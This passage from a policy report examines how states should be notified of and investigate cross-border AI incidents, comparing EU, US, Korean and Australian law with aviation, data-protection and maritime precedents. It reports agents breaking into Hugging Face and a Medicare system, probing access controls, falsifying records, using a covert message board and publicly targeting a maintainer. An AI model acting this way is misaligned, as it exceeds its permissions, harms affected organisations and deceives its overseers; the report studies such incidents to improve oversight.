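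Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently, and ten incidents are a small sample. It is also hard to predict how the criteria would apply to the Medicare incident. If an agent that breaks into a government website counts as a loss of developer control, the incident would be escalated immediately under criterion 3. But the case of a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer after he rejected its work led only to an alert, even though the study lists it under loss of control.

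The study's most useful finding for affected states is that developers are usually the only ones who can see that something dangerous has happened inside their systems, while only outsiders can see the resulting harm. The study calls this detection asymmetry. A developer that has to notify governments only after confirmed harm may therefore never know that the duty has arisen. The duty to notify affected states should arise when the dangerous event occurs, even if there is no proof of damage yet.

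### Harm with no list of victims

After a plane crash, officials can use the passenger list to work out which states lost citizens, but nobody can list the voters whom AI-written propaganda persuaded. One of the influence operations in the study used more than 280 websites to plant pro-Kremlin claims in the material that AI models learn from, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 33% of the time. That figure does not measure any effect on an election.

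A state should probably count as affected if there is good evidence that someone targeted its election, even without proof that votes changed. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) notes that some influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence services and journalists. In such a case, the affected state might know more than the home state, which usually has more of the evidence, but be unwilling to reveal how it knows. A security service may also be better suited to the case than a safety investigator. Paragraph 5.11 of Annex 13 requires the investigator-in-charge to inform aviation security authorities if unlawful interference is suspected, and an AI rule could include a similar requirement.

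A coding model might write the same faulty password check into thousands of programs, putting every country that uses them at risk, perhaps before any has suffered a break-in. Each country's cyber security agency would then need a confidential warning and a fix. Giving every country a seat in the investigation would be pointless, and publishing the flaw immediately would help criminals. If break-ins follow, investigators could treat them as one incident with a common cause, much as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to combine related failures.

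Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If harm of this kind counts as an incident, every state is affected all the time. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change instead, as banks do with fraud losses. A state could then count as affected when the rate among its own users rose well above normal. Only developers have the data to measure this rate, and they do not use common definitions.

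Paragraph 5.27 gives no state any rights after a near miss, because a near miss has no victims. Some near misses still have an obvious target. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Australia had good reason to want to know how they had tried. A state should count as affected if its systems were the target of a failed attempt. If a developer stops an agent before it has chosen a target, no state has a special claim, and a published account of the failure would be more useful to everyone.

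### What a state of origin owes its neighbours

International law already has a term for a country that is at risk but not yet harmed, the "State likely to be affected". In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on hazardous activities whose effects cross borders. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) distinguish this state from the "State of origin", where the activity takes place or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it.

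The state of origin must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least minimise the risk. It must require prior authorisation for the activity and assess the possible harm. If the assessment finds a significant risk, the state of origin must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information and wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorise the activity. A state that suspects a risk but has received no notice can request it. During the consultations that may follow, it can ask for measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity.

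While the activity is under way, both states must exchange all available information relevant to preventing harm, and must continue for as long as they consider appropriate, even after the activity ends. In an emergency, the state of origin must notify the other state without delay, by the fastest means it has. By that standard, the 84 days between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email were far too long. But the duty falls on the government, which may not have known about the access. Article 5 partly addresses this by requiring states to set up suitable monitoring.

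Two features limit what Australia or Kenya could gain from the articles. First, they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences" (Article 1). An agent that shut down hospital equipment might qualify, although a lawyer could object that running a model in another country has no physical effect across the border. Copying files from a statistics portal almost certainly would not qualify. Second, Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets. That might include much of what an AI investigator would want, although the state must still provide as much as it can.

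The third limit is that the articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no UN treaty based on the drafts. Some of the underlying duties bind states anyway. In its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prevent cross-border environmental damage as customary law, but it has not extended that rule to AI.

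The articles give an affected state no right to investigate in the state of origin, whether by sending officials there, questioning a company's staff or demanding its records. The nearest provision is Article 19, on disputes about how the articles apply. If the two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle such a dispute, either can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. If one state nominates nobody within three months, the other can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint a single neutral commissioner.

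This prevents the state of origin from blocking an inquiry by refusing to take part. However, the commission has no stated power to compel evidence, and the parties need only consider its findings in good faith. If the state of origin used all the time available, nine months could pass before a commissioner was appointed, and a developer might have deleted its logs by then.

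## Investigative powers that states hold under present AI law

No treaty gives a state the right to investigate an AI incident, so each government must rely on the powers in its own law. As of late 2026, most of these are enforcement powers, which a regulator or prosecutor uses to find out whether a company broke the law. The EU has the broadest powers written specifically for AI, and California has a reporting law with a very high threshold. Australia has no AI law yet, but it has a board that can review cyber incidents without assigning blame.

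### What developers must report to the EU

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that these providers must address, in a press release that appears in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

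The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death.

The Act is less clear about how serious an incident must be. It defines a serious incident by the harm an AI system causes and does not adapt that definition to models. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a message board. The other involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had targeted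 it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw.

OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If the company is right, there may have been nothing to report. But OpenAI made that judgement itself, and the AI Office had no incident report to check it against. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident was the most serious of its known incidents.

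None of these reports has to go to a government outside the EU. Article 78 of the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under an agreement that protects it, but does not require them to. The AI Office could therefore hold a report about harm in Kenya and have no duty to tell the Kenyan government.

### What the AI Office can demand

Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only a year later. Its AI Office has held these powers since 2 August 2026. The four incidents of 2026 took place in the spring and summer, most or all of them before that date. A company would probably contest a fine for anything it did before then.

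The AI Office can begin with a "structured dialogue", a formal conversation with the developer. Under Article 91 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*), the Commission can then request the documents the Act requires the developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A company that sends incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

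If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU without first suspecting a breach, which is the closest the Act comes to a safety investigation.

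An evaluation can show how a model tends to behave, but investigators need the logs to establish what it did in a particular incident. The AI Office would have to request those logs under Article 91, which ties the request to compliance. An air accident investigator, by contrast, can request any relevant record without suspecting a breach of the rules.

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, extended the AI Office's role in July 2026. According to its recitals, the AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. OpenAI's chatbot is an example. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, including on-site inspection. National authorities still supervise other companies that deploy them.

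A national authority that wants the AI Office to act on one of these systems must send a request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a company deletes its logs after 60 days, they could be gone before the AI Office answers. EU officials also cannot inspect an office in San Francisco unless the United States agrees, so the new inspection power is most useful against companies with staff and records in Europe.

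The AI Office is also small for this work. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 people work on AI safety, and they have to cover every provider of advanced models as well as any incident.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within about two months. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

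Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests again in Dublin on 14 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them that day as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU. It had part of the answer for Hugging Face. The platform operates globally and the break-in affected customers in the EU, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

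On the day of Virkkunen's first announcement, the AI Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its members warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning of systemic risk that gives the office grounds to evaluate a model.

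By 6 December, almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission had the companies' replies but had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so that month or in January. Stanciuc notes that the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales.

### Whether the Act covers testing

The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market or into service. The developers were testing or training their models in at least three of the four incidents. If the exclusion applies, the AI Office may have no power over those incidents, and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was voluntary.

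Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He said its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an escaped agent into service.

Bot Mutiny quotes an anonymous Commission official who reads the Act differently. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

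Scannell has the better argument on the wording. The exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether a model is on the market, not on where its effects are felt, and the article doesn't contain the official's test. The comparison with a virus explains why the law should cover escapes but doesn't show that it already does.

The Commission could also argue that the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent that breaks into a live company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an accident well.

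The developer's duty to assess and reduce risk offers a more promising argument. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, well before release. On that view, a developer has to manage the risks of an unreleased model too, though guidelines cannot override an exclusion in the Act itself. The Commission would have an easier case if any model in the tests was already on sale in the EU at the time, because the exclusion would not cover that model.

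The official's reading also means that the Commission must know where the harm occurred before it can be sure of its power to investigate, because the Act would apply only when an escape affects the EU market. In Anthropic's case, the Commission had to ask the company for this information. A company that disputes the Commission's jurisdiction may be the only party with the facts needed to settle the dispute.

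An affected member state could still treat the intrusion as a crime. But EU law on attacks against information systems requires intent, and prosecutors might struggle to find a person who intended an agent to break into a system.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

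California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet this threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The statute's definition makes the likely reason clear. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, above the statute's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
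- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest to covering the incident. A regulator could have argued that the agents' unapproved message board and falsified records were deception, but would also have had to show that this deception increased the risk of a catastrophe.

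California's Office of Emergency Services has few means of investigating AI incidents. SB 53 gives it no power to enter a developer's premises, demand logs or test a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. California may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but the statute does not mention foreign governments.

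New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law by the advocacy group ARI, counted three states with frontier safety statutes by August 2026.

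Shorter deadlines would have helped Australia only a little in the Medicare case. In California and New York, the deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare access. A 72-hour limit would have removed most of the 29 days between that discovery and the email to Services Australia, but the report would have gone to the California or New York government rather than the Australian government.

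### The federal inquiry and the lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened the first known federal inquiries. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Such a demand works much like a subpoena, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce it.

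The FTC can therefore obtain documents that METR could only request. But its main power concerns unfair and deceptive business practices, so it has more reason to investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety than why an agent ignored its limits. The answers may overlap, but an investigator trying to prevent another incident would most need to know why the agent ignored its limits.

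California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the same break-in that state officials had found too minor for a mandatory report. The two decisions are legally consistent, because a company can be liable for damage far below $1 billion. Still, the threshold gave California no right to an early report on an incident it later thought serious enough to take to court. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's computer crime law, a case OpenAI calls completely without merit.

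Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the FTC may choose to share evidence with foreign law enforcement agencies, or gather it for them, if they are investigating practices similar to those the FTC polices. Australia's consumer regulator might obtain some of OpenAI's records this way. An agency concerned only with safety would have trouble qualifying.

### South Korea and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess risks, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they have done so. The Act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident.

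If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, send officials into a company's offices and order the company to correct the problem. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, so officials have someone to question. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. Officials may also be unable to get records that the local office does not hold.

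Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 provides for something closer to a safety investigation as Annex 13 defines it. The Act created a Cyber Incident Review Board, which examines serious incidents after the immediate response and recommends improvements. The board's reports must not apportion blame, and the Act limits how information that companies give the board can be used as evidence against them. If a company declines to provide documents voluntarily, the board can require it to produce them.

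The minister, the government's cyber security coordinator, the affected organisation or a member of the board can refer an incident to the board. The Medicare access might qualify because it involved a new kind of technology and caused public concern, but it is unclear whether anyone has referred it. Even with a referral, the board would struggle to enforce a demand for records in California, and it must avoid interfering with other investigations.

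| Jurisdiction | Duty to report AI incidents | Power to obtain evidence | Sharing with other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Documents, information and access to the model | Allowed under confidentiality agreements |
| California | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Mainly through the attorney general and the courts | No provision for foreign governments |
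| New York | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Through the state's enforcement powers | No known duty |
| United States (FTC) | None | Civil investigative demands | Allowed for similar enforcement cases |
| South Korea | No deadline for individual incidents | Documents and entry to offices, if it suspects a violation | No known duty |
| Australia | None specific to AI | Documents, through the review board | No known duty |

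### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

Most governments are in a weaker position than these. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but no company at the frontier. It records each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses or the reporting of serious incidents.

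Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, and eleven had provisions on all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, so an official might have to argue about whether they covered a model. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions had a binding rule that required developers to have their models evaluated.

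Where reporting duties exist, they usually come from older laws, such as those on banking or data protection. They therefore apply to the bank or hospital that uses an AI system, not to the company that trained the model. In the recruitment example, a government might be able to question the agency but not the American developer. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all bodies set up to evaluate models lacked the power to act on their findings.

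The survey is a working paper with data to 30 July 2026, and some countries are legislating quickly. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties on providers. Such a law in Kenya might give the rejected nurse's government a right to question the developer, but the government would still have to persuade a company with no office in Nairobi to answer.

A government can also operate the AI system involved in an incident. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten of its own evaluation runs. If such an agent broke into a foreign company's computers, the British government would be the operator, and any British investigation would need to be independent of the institute.

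### What parallel enforcement does to the evidence

By December, the European Commission, the FTC and California's attorney general were pursuing OpenAI over its agents or its safety record, while Australia had its own taskforce and parliamentary inquiry. None of them led the others, and each had its own legal question, deadlines and confidentiality rules. OpenAI could see all of its correspondence with these governments, but each government could be sure of seeing only its own part.

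Inconsistencies between a company's confidential replies to different regulators might be hard to spot. OpenAI's email to Services Australia and its later public statement differed on whether the model had accessed credentials, but anyone could compare them once both were public.

Developers also have good reason to be careful about what they write down. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes companies' reluctance to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure. After a 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The bank had already shared the report with several regulators and about fifty employees, which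 helped persuade the court that it was an ordinary business document.

A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude from this that it is safest to keep internal reports short. In aviation, paragraph 5.12 of Annex 13 gives witness statements and draft reports some protection from such demands. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, its interviews and notes had no equivalent protection, and its findings are now available to everyone suing OpenAI.

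The separation between safety and enforcement is also weaker when the same person has a role in both. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR researchers whom OpenAI let into its premises, is also a member of the European Commission's Scientific Panel. He serves in a personal capacity and has signed a declaration of confidentiality, and there is no suggestion that he has misused anything he learned. But a company might hesitate to admit an outside researcher who also advises its regulator.

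It is hard to tell whether developers have become less candid. OpenAI gave METR substantial access when lawsuits were already foreseeable, and it has since notified many organisations of incidents and welcomed a duty to report. The threat of enforcement may have encouraged some of this openness. The next serious incident will be the first good test, now that several lawsuits and inquiries have followed OpenAI's disclosures.

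Enforcement also has advantages. A regulator can fine a company for a misleading answer, whereas METR could only note what was missing. Several inquiries may also uncover something that one would miss. But regulators can compel documents more easily than explanations. In its 1989 *Orkem* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not force a company in a competition case to give answers that admitted an infringement. If the same limit applies under the AI Act, OpenAI would have to hand over its containment plans but might not have to explain why it thought they were good enough.

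### The missing independent investigation

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, criticises both the EU's and the American states' rules for not ensuring independent investigations of serious incidents. In the EU, OpenAI could meet its duty to report the Hugging Face incident without an outside investigation and without routinely sharing the lessons with other developers. METR's work produced useful lessons, but METR needed an invitation to do it.

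The brief recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Governments would also extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would close any gap the EU's testing exclusion left. They would specify which data developers must preserve, require better ways to trace an agent to its developer, and check that companies fix the failures investigators find.

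To protect candid reporting, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would shield a company from some legal consequences if it reported early and honestly. IAPS made a similar proposal two years earlier. The hard part is deciding how much a safe harbour should cover. If it covered the incident itself, Hugging Face might be unable to recover its losses. Covering only what the company says in its report would be closer to aviation, where prosecutors can still bring a case but must normally build it from other evidence.

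CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The United States has already tried a similar body for cyber security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which published a critical report on Microsoft in 2024 although it had no power to subpoena evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An investigator whom the government can dismiss during an investigation has little of the independence that Annex 13 requires.

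A national agency with secure funding and legal powers would solve much of this for incidents within one country. For the Medicare incident, an American agency could compel OpenAI to produce its records but would have no obligations to Australia. An Australian agency would have to explain the incident to its public without the power to compel those records. If both countries set up agencies, they would still need to agree which one ran the investigation.

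## Choosing the lead state: candidate rules and the case for each

If the United States and Australia both had independent AI investigators, each would have had a good reason to lead the Medicare investigation, Australia because its agency was harmed and the United States because the company was based there. Annex 13 settles such contests by where the accident happened, but an AI incident may happen in several places, or in none that anyone can identify quickly.

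Governments could choose a lead state in at least five other ways. They could name the state most harmed, the developer's home state or the host state. They could also let the states concerned agree on a lead or put a joint team in charge. Shipping, data protection, medical devices and industrial accidents already have rules that resemble most of these.

### What the published proposals leave open

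In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious AI incidents. The Future Society's account of the session, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, describes incidents in one country caused by a model from a second country running on infrastructure in a third. It recommends secure channels for sharing information about them, and national reporting systems that can work together without being identical. It also warns that unclear authority wastes critical time in a crisis, but its recommendations on cross-border work leave open who would have authority over an investigation.

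Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, proposes compatible investigation procedures, common incident categories and event records that work across borders, with controlled access to sensitive data. These would help investigators connect an incident with the companies responsible for the model, the hardware and any later changes. They would be equally useful whichever state led the investigation, so they do not determine which state should lead.

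Chatzipanagiotis argues, in Ansari's summary, that the EU should copy aviation by separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. Each country would then know what kind of body to set up, but two such bodies could still claim the same incident. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria to help governments decide when an incident needs international coordination, but not who should coordinate it.

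According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), there is no agreement on whether harm from many separate deployments of one model is one incident or many. This question comes before the choice of a lead. When one model harms a Brazilian patient and a Portuguese patient in separate deployments, each country can lead its own investigation if the harms count as two incidents. If they count as one, the two governments need a rule for choosing the lead.

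### A triage tool that harms patients in two countries

In an invented case, an American developer licenses a copy of its model to a German firm. The firm trains the model further on medical data, sells it as a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and runs the tool on rented computers in the United Arab Emirates. A Brazilian hospital group uses the tool in Brazil and Portugal. After an update, the tool starts to rank some heart attacks as non-urgent, and the resulting delays seriously injure 30 patients in Brazil and five in Portugal.

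No one company can explain what happened. The hospitals know how long patients waited and whether nurses checked the rankings. The German firm has the update and the log of requests. The American developer knows how it trained and tested the original model, but it handed over a copy of the model and so has no record of how the tool was used. The cloud company in the Emirates can confirm when the machines ran and what they connected to.

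Brazil could not count on much help from current law. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU now legally requires AI providers to report serious incidents. Brazil has an AI bill with provisions on reporting but has not enacted it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents, although that duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report the result. The German firm might therefore conduct the first investigation into its own product and tell no government what it found.

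### The state most harmed

Brazil would lead under this rule, because 30 of the 35 injured patients were there. The argument has three premises:

1. The country with the most victims has the strongest reason to find the cause.
2. Officials can work out which country that is before they know the cause.
3. The lead does not need to hold the evidence, because other countries can send it copies of digital records.

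The assumption that officials can work out which country suffered most is open to challenge. In the first week, Portuguese doctors might have found four cases and Brazilian doctors two, only because the Portuguese had looked harder. Some harms also have no common measure. If the tool had injured five patients in Portugal and cost Brazilian hospitals €50 million, officials could argue for months about which country had suffered more.

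A rule could reduce this problem by counting only serious injuries and deaths known on a fixed date, such as fourteen days after the first notification. The lead would then stay where it was unless the states agreed to move it. This might give the lead to the country with fewer victims, but that country would still have victims. A fixed date would not help when the harm is equal, as in the attack on ten hospitals. The thresholds that admit harmed states to an investigation would not help either, since several states could pass them. Drawing lots would settle a tie quickly, though arbitrarily.

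The premise about copies depends on someone making the company hand them over. Brazil can require the hospital group to produce its logs, but it cannot require the German firm or the American developer to produce theirs. Supporters of this rule therefore need a second rule that obliges Germany and the United States to collect those records for Brazil, much as a host state would have to collect a cloud company's records.

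European data protection law gives harmed states the lead only in local cases. Under Article 56 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country. It must first inform the authority in the company's main EU country, which has three weeks to decide whether to take over the case. When the harm spreads to several countries, the company's main EU country takes the lead, whereas the most-harmed rule would give it to the state that suffered the most harm.

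### The developer's home state

The case for the home state rests on its legal power over the developer and on the efficiency of studying the model once for everyone. It also assumes that the home state will work as hard for injured foreigners as for its own citizens, despite a possible conflict of interest.

Since 2018, the GDPR has assigned a lead authority when a company handles personal data in several EU member states. The lead goes to the authority in the state of the company's main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. Many large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads a large share of the most important cases.

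Critics have accused Ireland of being slow and lenient, and its early cases give them some support. The commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and took two years to send the other authorities a draft decision, which proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Several of them objected, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. In a case about Meta's transfers of European data to the United States, Ireland proposed to stop the transfers but not to impose a fine, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion in May 2023.

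Both fines rose because the GDPR lets other countries overrule the lead. The lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects a reasoned objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat. The board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex. If it still lacks that majority, it decides by a simple majority within two more weeks, and the chair breaks a tie. The board can also settle disputes over which country has the main establishment.

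Supporters of a home-state lead can therefore argue that bias is tolerable if other states can correct it. This argument is strong inside the EU, where member states have a common court and can take binding votes, but Brazil and the United States share neither arrangement for AI. Voting is also a better way to set a fine than to find out why a model misjudged heart attacks.

The board can also order the lead to investigate further, a power that would suit an incident investigation better. In December 2022 it told Ireland to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used personal data. Ireland challenged the board's right to do this, and the EU's General Court rejected the challenge in January 2025. To address the delays, the EU has since adopted a regulation that applies from 2027 and gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in most cases,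 with up to 12 more for complex ones.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority there, so each national authority may act alone. An AI rule would have the same gap if volunteers in several countries released a model together and had no head office.

EU law on medical devices gives the company's state a weaker form of lead. Article 89 of the Medical Device Regulation applies when a serious incident, or a cluster of them, causes concern about the same device in more than one member state. The national authorities then coordinate their assessments and, when necessary, choose a coordinating authority. Unless they agree otherwise, this role goes to the authority of the state where the manufacturer has its registered place of business, which prevents a deadlock over who coordinates. The other authorities can still make their own assessments and take measures to protect patients,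 so a lenient coordinator cannot stop a stricter country from acting.

The manufacturer of a medical device is the company that markets it under its own name. For the triage tool, this definition would make Germany the lead state rather than the United States, and Germany would be the better choice because it can get access to both the update and the request log. The EU procedure itself would not start, however, because Portugal is the only member state where the tool hurt anyone. A home-state rule for AI would need to specify which company's home state leads when one firm trains a model and another adapts it.

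### The host state

The closest precedent for a host-state lead is the 1992 Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents, negotiated by members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. It defines the "Party of origin" as the party or parties under whose jurisdiction an industrial accident occurs or could occur. The party of origin must work to prevent accidents and notify affected states without delay if one happens. The convention does not assign anyone to investigate the cause, but the party of origin is the natural investigator because the plant is on its territory.

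It makes sense to let the state that controls a chemical plant investigate a leak there, because it can stop the leak, preserve the evidence and question the staff. The broken valve and the people who maintained it are in the same place. But the argument depends on the state that controls the machinery also being able to find the explanation. In the triage case, the Emirates could switch off the servers but could learn little from them about why an update in Germany had changed the ranking of heart attacks.

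Defenders of the rule could limit it to cases where the hosting itself failed or where the deployer ran the system on its own premises. If a Portuguese hospital ran the tool on a server in its basement, Portugal would have the machine, the logs and the patients. With this limit the rule makes sense, but it no longer covers most AI systems that people use over the internet.

Under the convention, if states disagree about whether an activity is hazardous enough to fall under the treaty, any of them can put the question to an inquiry commission. Each side appoints one expert, and those two choose a president. The commission has two months to give an advisory opinion and can take up to two more. An AI agreement could use a similar panel to decide which state qualifies as lead, but the panel would have to work much faster because some logs might not last two months.

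### A lead that the states agree on

In shipping, the states concerned choose who investigates. When a casualty happens in a coastal state's territory, the IMO's Casualty Investigation Code requires the coastal state and the flag state to consult each other and try to agree on which of them will investigate. They can also agree on a third country, or on several countries together, from among the "substantially interested" states. The Code's main requirements have been mandatory since 2010.

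That group is much wider than the five state roles in Annex 13. It includes states whose citizens died or were seriously injured, states that suffered serious harm or environmental damage, and states with important information. The investigating state must let all of them take part as far as practicable. In the triage case, Brazil and Portugal would both qualify because of their injured patients, and Germany and the United States would probably qualify because of the information they hold.

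If the states cannot agree, each keeps whatever right or duty it already had to investigate, so a deadlock leads to parallel investigations. For a very serious casualty, the flag state must still ensure that an investigation takes place. Similarly, the Law of the Sea Convention, which IMO quotes, requires the flag state to hold an inquiry into certain casualties on the high seas and to cooperate with any inquiry that another affected state holds. Flag states have a reason to compromise because, under the code, a flag state that participates fully in another state's investigation has met its own duty.

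Agreement is attractive mainly because it lets governments consider things that no fixed rule covers. Portugal might be the best lead in the triage case because its investigators share a language with Brazil's and can approach German authorities as EU partners. Yet it has few victims and is not home to the company that built the tool, and it would not be the lead under any of the three fixed rules.

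Supporters of an agreed lead also expect governments to cooperate more willingly with an investigator they have chosen. Their argument assumes that the governments can agree before the evidence disappears. A government that wants to protect a company could prolong the talks until the logs expire. A remedy is to require every state to preserve records as soon as it receives notice, whichever state leads, and to set a deadline after which a default lead takes over. The maritime code lets each government start its own investigation in the meantime, which protects the evidence it can reach but not the evidence in other countries.

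### EgyptAir flight 990: a lead handed over by consent

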